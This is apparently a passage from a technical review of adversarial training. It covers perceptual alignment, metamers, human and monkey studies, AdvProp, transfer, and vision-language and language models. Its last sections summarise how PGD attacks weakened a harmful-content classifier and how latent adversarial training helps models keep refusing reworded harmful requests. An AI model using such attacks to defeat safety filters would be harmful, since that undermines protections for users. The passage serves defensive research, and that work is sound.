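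Linear classifiers show why training might have this effect. Their input gradient is their weights multiplied by a single number, so a picture of the gradient is a picture of the weights. Adversarial training shrinks the weights on features that an attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with almost no relation to the label, some of which may have matched it by chance in the training images. The adversarially trained classifier, with an attack budget of 0.2, gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by that budget. That left mainly the pixels where one digit usually has ink and the other doesn't, which is also where a person would look.

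A similar argument applies to deep networks. Those trained adversarially learn to ignore permitted perturbations, as people do. An attacker who wants to change their answer therefore has to alter something larger, and people are more likely to notice that.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a more precise explanation. Photographs vary along only some of the directions in pixel space. If a network is much less sensitive to changes in the other directions, its gradient must point mostly along the directions in which photographs differ. The paper compared input gradients with an estimate of the score, the direction of change that would most increase a picture's probability under the distribution of real images. On CIFAR-10, the two became more similar as robustness increased. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the similarity fell again in excessively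 robust networks, which were also less accurate, probably because training against very large perturbations forces a network to ignore differences that people use.

Perceptual alignment is a by-product of training on attacks, but it also seems to make classifiers more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients. These classifiers became significantly more robust, and more so when their gradients were better aligned.

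None of these experiments measured what people see. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims about human alignment still rested mostly on visualisations of networks, and called for proper tests comparing robust networks with human perception.

### Images with matching internal responses

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran such a test. In the study of human perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same values at one stage of a network as a natural image does. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

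1. Run a photograph through the network and record the values at a chosen stage.
2. Start a new image from random noise.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent until its values at that stage nearly match the recorded ones.
4. Keep the result only if the match is far closer than for random pairs of images and the network gives both images the same label.

Once the values match at one stage, they also match at every later stage. If the network discards only information that people don't need to recognise the object, people should recognise the metamer as easily as the photograph. About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

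Metamers from early stages usually looked much like the original photograph, and people recognised them. Recognition declined from stage to stage. For all ten standard networks tested, it was close to chance at the last stages, where many of the metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Training on images with conflicting textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers easier to recognise.

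Feather and colleagues tested five adversarially trained image networks, and people recognised the late-stage metamers of every one significantly more often than those of the matching standard network. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not bring the same benefit. But late-stage metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs for every network, and the test makes them seem more recognisable than they are, because with only 16 categories to choose from, people can score above chance even on badly distorted images.

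More robustness did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample of 25 could easily miss a moderate relationship. Clearer evidence came from two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal maps before shrinking them, and the other began with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. People found the first network's metamers much easier to recognise.

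A network can be robust without having recognisable metamers, and vice versa. Robustness requires that the network not react to small changes that people ignore, whereas its metamers are unrecognisable when it misses differences that people notice. Adversarial training directly penalises only the unwanted reactions, so a robust network could still respond to some patch of noise exactly as it responds to a picture of a dog.

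Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. The other networks usually failed to classify late-stage metamers from a standard network, but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. People also tended to recognise the metamers that other networks classified well. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some of the quirks of individual networks, making them respond more like one another and more like people.

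### Changing what people report

If robust networks and people rely on some of the same features, a perturbation designed to change a robust network's answer should also change people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 people recruited online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The researchers made the perturbations with PGD on a standard ResNet-50 and three versions adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

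Perturbations from the version trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers the most. With a perturbation of ℓ2 length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the perturbation was designed to make the image look like a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network did not make people more likely to choose the target class, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of that class.

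The paper calls these perturbations small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart and random noise of length 30 hardly affects people's answers. They are still much larger than ordinary adversarial perturbations. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, changes each value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1. Perturbations needed a length of about 9 to get people to choose the target class even 10% of the time.

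A robust network can find an efficient way to redraw a dog as a bird, but a standard network limited to changes of the same size cannot. This is strong evidence that the robust network's features are closer to those people use. People can see changes of this size, however, so the experiment does not show that invisible perturbations can make a person mistake a dog for a bird.

The effect also occurred with photographs from outside ImageNet. When the original pictures were collected from the internet and social media, the perturbations led people to choose the target class 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often perturbations disrupted people's answers, so the effect was not limited to quick glimpses.

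However, perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second robust ResNet-50, trained from different starting weights. Because people chose from nine options, it is also unclear whether they would have named the target class without seeing it listed.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Other researchers have looked for the same overlap in the brain by recording from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, the last stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. Cells there respond to complex patterns, and many respond more to some kinds of object than to others.

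In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) attacked a model of a monkey's neurons, because nobody can compute a real neuron's gradient. Among the models they screened, an adversarially trained network was the best starting point. They fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to recordings from 21 sites in the monkey's brain and used PGD to find images that would change the model's predicted responses. They then showed these images to the monkey and retrained the model on the new recordings, repeating the process for six days.

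The researchers measured each site's sensitivity by dividing the change in its response by the normal spread of its responses to different photographs. On this measure, the units near the output of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's neurons. Units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. This second gap may be larger than measured, because the researchers attacked the networks using the networks' true gradients but attacked the neurons using only an imperfect model of them.

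Perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1 already had an effect, although that is a smaller change than turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a length of 1.73. Perturbations of length 10 to pictures from a site's least preferred category raised its response to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for its most preferred category. Yet the altered pictures usually did not look like the preferred category.

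This result complicates the case that robust networks see as people do. Two systems can be similarly sensitive without being sensitive to the same changes. A large change in activity at one site also need not change what the monkey recognises, since recognition depends on many neurons. Guo and colleagues did not test what the monkey recognised.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control several neural sites at once. On the first day of each experiment, they recorded responses to photographs, usually from about ten sites, and fitted a network model to the responses overnight. They used the model to design nearly imperceptible perturbations meant to raise the activity of chosen sites and leave the others unchanged, and tested them the next day.

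In tests on three monkeys, activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction. The intended change was about two and a half times as large as the unintended changes for single images, and nearly five times as large after averaging over images. The model generally predicted which patterns of activity would be easiest to produce, but overestimated how strong the effects would be. Its features therefore partly match those of the monkey's visual system.

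These experiments show how well particular models can steer neurons, but not how much adversarial training contributed. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 study on that question by Prince and others, who found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than non-robust ones.

### Images that divide two networks

If a perturbation moves both a network and a person towards "dog", they use some of the same evidence to recognize dogs, but they may still draw the line between dogs and other things in different places. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced a more demanding test in 2020 using "controversial stimuli", which are images that a program creates so that two networks confidently give them different labels. A person then classifies each image, and at most one of the networks can agree with that person.

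In that study, which used MNIST and CIFAR-10, people tended to agree with the robust network when only one of the two was robust. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the image. Unrecognisable images are a weak test of where class boundaries lie, because ordinary training does not teach classifiers to reject them.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that every image would contain object-like forms. They assigned class A to one network, f, and class B to another, g, and searched for generator settings that minimised

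−log f(A | image) − log g(B | image)

This loss is low only when each network gives its own assigned class a high probability. The search used an evolutionary algorithm that needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The eight classes were very different from one another and included lion, tailed frog, container ship and race car.

They used four ImageNet networks trained with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six pairs of networks and each of the 56 ordered pairs of classes, they kept the three most controversial images, 1,008 in total. Ten of the 60 participants judged each image, choosing between the two networks' labels and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table gives each network's results on the images designed to make it disagree with another network.

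| Network | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

None of the agreement scores differed significantly from the 50% expected by chance. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing. On images that all ten people classified the same way, the networks agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

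A separate measure took into account how confident the people and the networks were. It showed a weak positive relationship for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but no statistically significant relationship for the two transformers.

### Does choosing images for disagreement force the result?

Adversarially trained networks do see more as people do, but only in part. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them. If one network matches people 70% of the time on a set of images, the other matches them 30% of the time. Every network took part in the same number of pairs, so the four scores in the table must average about 50%, however good or bad the networks are.

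An individual network can score well above 50% in this design. Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of variation, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on the images designed to make it disagree with others. None of the four stood out this way with real people, as one would have if it had captured their category boundaries.

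But four networks that were all equally close to human judgment would also score about 50% each. Even if each network disagreed with people on only one image in a million, a search could find those images, and when two networks disagree about an image, at least one must be wrong. The near-chance scores therefore show that robust networks can be confidently wrong about images that people classify easily, but not how often this happens.

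This arithmetic does not affect results for networks that had no part in creating an image. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four networks on images designed to make the other three disagree, agreement with people rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. They also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 11.9 to 16.0.

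Even this comparison may favour people. The search looked for images on which robust networks disagree, and related networks may disagree on the same images. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, no more than they agreed with people. A search for images on which two people disagree might make human answers look just as inconsistent, but nobody can run such a search. The gap on ordinary photographs is therefore probably smaller than 14 points.

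Across the 17 networks in this test, Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between a network's accuracy under PGD, which ranged from 42.3% to 64.4%, and its agreement with people. The metamer results were similar, in that adversarial training helped but further gains in robustness did not clearly help more.

### Shared features, different boundaries

A simple model shows how a robust network can steer people's answers and yet fail to predict them. Suppose a positive score means "lion" and a negative one "container ship", and each score has two parts:

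person = s + p,  network 1 = s + u,  network 2 = s + v

Here s is evidence that people and both networks use, p is evidence that only people use, u is evidence that only network 1 uses, and v is evidence that only network 2 uses. An attack that pushes network 1 towards "lion" raises both s and u. If each rises by 2, the network's score for "lion" rises by 4 and the person's by 2. Both scores move towards "lion", but the person needs a larger perturbation than the network to change their answer.

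A search for controversial images has to make s + u positive and s + v negative. Raising s makes the first condition easier to meet but the second equally harder, so the search mostly changes u and v. A person's answer depends on s and p, and nothing in the search favors raising or lowering either one. People can still be confident and agree with one another, because they share p, but their answers have no particular connection with which network the search assigned to "lion".

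The model also explains why networks that weren't used in the search did better than chance, since they share s with people. If s, p and the new network's own evidence vary independently by the same amount, the network will agree with people two-thirds of the time. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the closeness to the measured 67.3% is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a network can share much of its evidence with people and still often disagree with them.

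There is little reason to expect adversarial training to remove this disagreement, because it constrains a network's classifications only within a small distance of the training photographs, and the BigGAN images were not limited to those regions. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar limit when they generated images that robust networks classified confidently. These images looked right to people only for the few classes with the lowest-dimensional perceptual manifolds.

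The experiments may also have reached different results partly because they used different networks. Gaziv and colleagues changed people's answers with networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and found that networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were significantly worse at this. Reznik and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ networks. Running the controversial-image test on ℓ2 networks would show whether they also come closer to people's category boundaries.

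A different training objective might help more. Generative classifiers learn what images of each class look like, not only how to separate the classes, so their training also affects how they treat images far from any photograph of the class. In the 2020 experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, generative classifiers predicted people's judgments of controversial images better than the purely discriminative networks did, including the adversarially trained ones. Reznik and colleagues note that this advantage has yet to be tested on ImageNet.

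## What else does training on adversarial examples improve?

Adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can see, so they might also be better at tasks that don't involve attacks, although their lower accuracy on unmodified images suggests the opposite. Researchers have looked for benefits in ordinary classification, learning new tasks and generating images, and have applied the same training to models that process text.

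### Higher accuracy on ordinary photographs

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, first trained EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized convolutional network, only on adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after standard training. When they switched to training on unaltered pictures after 175 epochs, accuracy recovered to within 0.2 points of the standard network's. A larger network, EfficientNet-B7, ended up 0.3 points ahead of its standard version, so it had evidently learned something useful from the adversarial images.

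Xie and colleagues suspected that mixing clean and adversarial images disrupted batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on adversarial ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. In an evenly mixed batch, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is √2, so a typical clean value of 1 becomes (1 − 2)/√2, or about −0.71, instead of the 0 it would become in a batch of clean images. The network also stores these averages to use at test time, so the mixture would distort its answers on clean test images too.

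Their method, AdvProp, therefore gives adversarial images their own normalisation layers:

1. Compute an adversarial version of each image in the batch with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Run the clean images through the main normalisation layers and the adversarial ones through the auxiliary layers. Both groups share all the other weights.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.
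4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

The table compares three ways of training EfficientNet-B7. In mixed training, the network uses all the same layers for clean and adversarial images. ImageNet-C contains blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures. Stylized-ImageNet contains pictures repainted with other textures.

| Test set | Standard | Mixed | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
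| ImageNet-C, error score (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The gains were much larger on the difficult pictures than on ordinary ones. On ordinary pictures, separate normalisation hardly mattered for this network, but it did for others. For example, mixed training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. Xie and colleagues also found that larger networks benefited more. AdvProp added at most 0.4 points to EfficientNets smaller than B4 and at least 0.6 to larger ones.

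They used a budget of 4/255, whereas earlier attempts that lost accuracy on ImageNet used 16/255. A smaller budget keeps the adversarial images closer to the clean ones, so network size and attack strength both help explain why mixed training lowered accuracy in some experiments and not in others.

### Separate statistics or separate weights?

Batch normalisation also multiplies each feature by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. AdvProp duplicates the scales and offsets along with the averages, so its success does not show which of them matters. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested their effects separately in a ResNet-50. The network did about as well with shared averages but separate scales and offsets as it did with AdvProp. They also tried layers that normalise each image on its own, so that one image cannot distort another's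 averages. These networks still lost their robustness unless they had separate scales and offsets. The original explanation is therefore incomplete at best, because the network needs a few separate weights for each kind of image.

In a vision transformer, those weights can be very few. The network processes an extra vector, called the classification token, alongside the vectors for the image patches. Rebuffi and colleagues gave a ViT-B/16 one token for clean images and another for adversarial ones. The second token added only 768 weights to the model's 86 million. The table gives the model's ImageNet accuracy, with robust accuracy measured under 40-step PGD at 4/255.

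| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial images only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Mixed, all weights shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Mixed, two tokens: using the clean token | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Mixed, two tokens: using the adversarial token | 77.69% | 49.87% |

Giving the adversarial loss slightly more weight raised accuracy on clean images to 83.76% with the clean token, and robust accuracy to 52.19% with the other token. But the user has to choose one token, and the clean token offers no protection against attacks, so the gain in clean accuracy is separate from robustness.

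Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer from scratch on each of seven other datasets, and accuracy rose on all of them. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 94.63% to 97.07% with a budget of 2/255. Too large a budget could reverse the effect. On DMLab, a set of images from a simulated 3D environment, a budget of 1/255 raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but 8/255 lowered it by 2.0.

Clean training can also help robust networks. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) argue that robust networks usually lose accuracy partly because some image features are hard to learn from adversarial examples. They use clean training to reduce that loss.

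### Better images or just more computation?

AdvProp with a five-step attack takes seven passes per image: five to compute the perturbation, one to train on the perturbed image and one to train on the original. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) reduced this computation and measured how much of AdvProp's gain remained.

| ResNet-50 training | Computation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
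| Standard | 1× | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7× | 77.0% |
| The same, with fewer epochs | 1× | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3× | 77.5% |
| The same, with fewer epochs | 1× | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% |

Fast AdvProp attacks only a fifth of the images and uses the same backward pass to compute the perturbation and train the network, so its 0.3-point gain cannot come from extra computation. Some of the gain might come from random noise, because the method also trains on the noisy starting points of its attacks. The larger gains are harder to interpret because the standard network in these comparisons never received three or seven times as much training.

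Other evidence suggests that the adversarial images do contribute. The one-step version of AdvProp was more accurate than the five-step version and used less than half the computation. When Rebuffi and colleagues used one-step attacks on their transformer, clean accuracy fell to about 81%, below that of standard training, even though training still included the extra passes. They suspect catastrophic overfitting, in which the attack no longer produces images that fool the network.

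Data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly cropped, recoloured or blended copies of its images, gives some of the same gains with less computation. Xie and colleagues compared AdvProp with AutoAugment, a set of such changes chosen by an automated search. On EfficientNet-B7, AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp added 0.9 and the two together added 1.2. On the smallest network, AutoAugment did better than AdvProp.

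The overlap was much greater in a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*, learned a single perturbation for the whole training set and updated it during training. The perturbation combined a fine pattern with coarser ones made of square blocks, and the blocks could change by much larger amounts than single pixels could. Training took about twice as long as usual.

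| Augmentation | Standard training | With the shared perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 72.90% | 74.87% | 1.97 points |
| Strong | 79.85% | 80.28% | 0.44 points |

Strong augmentation alone added nearly seven points without lengthening the training, so it could provide most of the perturbation's benefit with less computation. Chiang and colleagues still measured gains of 0.7 to 1.8 points on four harder test sets, including ImageNet-A, when they added the perturbation to strong augmentation. They also found that a shared perturbation without the coarse blocks lowered accuracy. In their settings, the largest blocks could change by up to 160/255, so this perturbation is closer to a visible change in lighting or colour than to an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

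Rebuffi and colleagues still gained 1.1 points with strong augmentation, using a larger transformer with separate tokens. AdvProp therefore helps transformers too, but how much it helps depends on the network and the rest of the training setup.

### Learning new tasks

People who have only a few thousand pictures usually adapt a network trained on ImageNet instead of training an image classifier from scratch. This is called transfer learning. One way to do it is to keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on the values in its last internal layer. The other way, fine-tuning, updates all the weights and takes more computation.

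In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared standard and robust convolutional networks on twelve datasets, seven of which appear in the table. The robust networks often transferred better, despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. This was unexpected because standard networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better.

| New task | Fixed network: standard | Fixed network: robust | Fine-tuned: standard | Fine-tuned: robust |
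|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Car models | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

Across all twelve datasets, the robust networks were ahead by an average of 5.2 points with fixed weights and 0.8 points after fine-tuning. The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the 5.2-point lead. Systems that locate objects in a scene or trace their outlines also worked better when they started from robust networks.

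ImageNet accuracy and robustness each seem to help a network transfer to other datasets, and adversarial training gives up some accuracy to gain robustness. When Salman and colleagues trained different network designs with the same ℓ2 perturbation limit of 3, the designs that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training lowered one design's ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78%, but raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning from 96.08% to 97.27%.

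The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but usually about a tenth as large for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference. A CIFAR picture has to be enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels a side for an ImageNet network, so each original pixel becomes a block of 49. Changing the original pixel by a given amount then produces an ℓ2 change seven times as large. A network trained to ignore changes below a certain ℓ2 size can therefore still respond to the details of an enlarged picture, but it might miss the fine details that distinguish two kinds of aircraft.

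To test this, they shrank the pictures in all twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The best budgets then followed nearly the same pattern as for CIFAR. So the largest gains in the table may reflect an advantage on blurry, enlarged pictures more than on new tasks in general.

Robust transformers have not shown the same advantage. Rebuffi and colleagues adapted their ViT-B/16 networks to five datasets. When they trained only the final classifier, the adversarially trained network averaged 73.44% accuracy and the standard one 78.76%. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the two were almost equal, at 87.29% and 87.35%. This was not a direct replication, because they used one ℓ∞ budget, while Salman and colleagues chose the best of several ℓ2 budgets for each task. A smaller budget might have helped the transformer.

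The network trained with two tokens did better than either, reaching 88.40% after fine-tuning. A mixture of clean and adversarial images therefore seems to prepare transformers for new tasks better than adversarial images alone. But both studies started from ImageNet, and many current systems start from networks trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Those networks may already have learned what adversarial training adds.

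### Pictures from a classifier

Large perturbations computed on a robust network can turn a picture of one class into a recognisable picture of another. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* to make and edit images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and no image generator. They created a picture of a class by sampling a random image from a distribution with the same pixel averages and correlations as photographs of that class, then running PGD to raise the probability the network assigned to the class.

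With small changes to what PGD minimised, the method could also edit pictures. To fill a hole in a photograph, for example, they minimised

loss(x′, y) + λ · (size of the changes outside the hole)

The first term draws features of class y into the picture, and the second keeps the intact part as it was. They also turned horses into zebras and sketches into realistic animals, and painted features such as grass onto chosen areas by raising the value of a single unit inside the network. The benefit was less clear for sharpening low-resolution pictures. The results looked crisper, but they scored 21.53 on a standard measure of fidelity, compared with 21.30 for ordinary interpolation.

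The robust classifier's generated ImageNet pictures did well on one measure of image quality and badly on another. Their Inception Score, which is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes, was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading generator. But their FID, the statistical distance from real photographs, was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues gave a plausible explanation: the pictures are adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so they may have inflated the confidence of the classifier behind the Inception Score.

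Generators have since improved so much that a robust classifier is no longer a competitive way to make pictures. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) reported an FID of 2.27 on ImageNet for a diffusion model. The experiment is more useful as evidence about features, because the ImageNet network that produced these pictures was only 45% accurate and was never trained to generate images.

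### Vision-language models

In a vision-language model such as LLaVA, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a language model takes these vectors as input along with a question about the picture. Since the encoder is a neural network that takes pixels, PGD works on it much as it does on a classifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports these accuracies for two such models on 500 questions.

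| ℓ∞ budget | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The table probably overstates how well the two models withstand attacks. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, and the scoring accepted answers that only partly matched. The attack may also have been too weak, since failing even when any change is allowed is a common sign of a weak attack. The comparison between the models is even less reliable. Meta reports 75.2% for Llama 3.2 Vision on the full test, so something in the set-up probably lowered its score.

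Adversarial attacks can also weaken safety filters. The same paper cites Meta's own test of a model that screens pictures and conversations for harmful content. PGD at 8/255 raised the rate at which the model misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%, and Meta recommended adversarial training before deployment.

Researchers have focused on making the encoder, usually a version of CLIP, robust. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial ImageNet pictures so that each still matched the text for its correct class. Robust accuracy rose by an average of 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets, so robustness can transfer to tasks outside the fine-tuning data.

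That method needs labelled pictures and changes how the encoder describes images, which can confuse a language model that has learned to read the original descriptions. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Robust CLIP* by minimising

average over x of [ max over permitted δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² ]

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ is the copy being trained. The copy learns to produce the same output for an attacked picture as the original does for the clean one. It can then replace the encoder in LLaVA without retraining the language model. LLaVA with the new encoder withstood attacks much better but was less accurate on clean pictures.

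In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a CLIP-type model from scratch on adversarial versions of captioned web images. They reported robust accuracy on ImageNet about 20 points higher than that of the best earlier models of this kind. They then also used adversarial images while teaching a LLaVA-type model to follow instructions, and reported robustness gains of about 30 points for captioning and 20 for answering questions. Training from scratch takes far more computation than fine-tuning, so these gains reflect the larger scale of training as well as the use of adversarial images from the start.

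### Language models

Attacks on text are harder to compute than attacks on images. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. With a list of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and a token can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. The model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector, but the moved vector usually doesn't correspond to any token. An attacker therefore has to try real tokens and check the results, and repeating this search for every training example is very slow. It is also hard to set a budget for the attacker's changes, because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

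Training can avoid the search by perturbing the vectors themselves, or the activations in later layers. These are ordinary lists of numbers, so PGD works on them:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max over ‖δ‖2 ≤ ε of loss(desired answer, given activations h + δ) ]

Early work on language models used adversarial training to improve ordinary performance, as AdvProp did for images. In *FreeLB* (2019), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two language models while perturbing their token vectors. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base but only from 88.5 to 88.8 for the larger and stronger RoBERTa-large.

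Later work applies adversarial training to language models that refuse harmful requests but comply when someone rewords them. The perturbation pushes the model towards complying, and the model is trained to refuse anyway. A second loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful, much as the clean term does in TRADES. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) found that perturbing activations protected a model better than training on attacks written in text, with orders of magnitude less computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturbed only the token vectors, and their models also became more resistant to attacks made of real text.

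That second result was not guaranteed, because many perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible text, and a cleverly worded request may change the activations by more than the limit used in training. So only tests with real text can show how well a model resists such requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues pointed out that a model can keep its scores on multiple-choice exams while refusing harmless requests in conversation, so those exams may not reveal a loss of usefulness. A model that refused everything would look perfectly robust, so a language model's robustness score means little without its refusal rate on harmless requests, measured in the same chat format.
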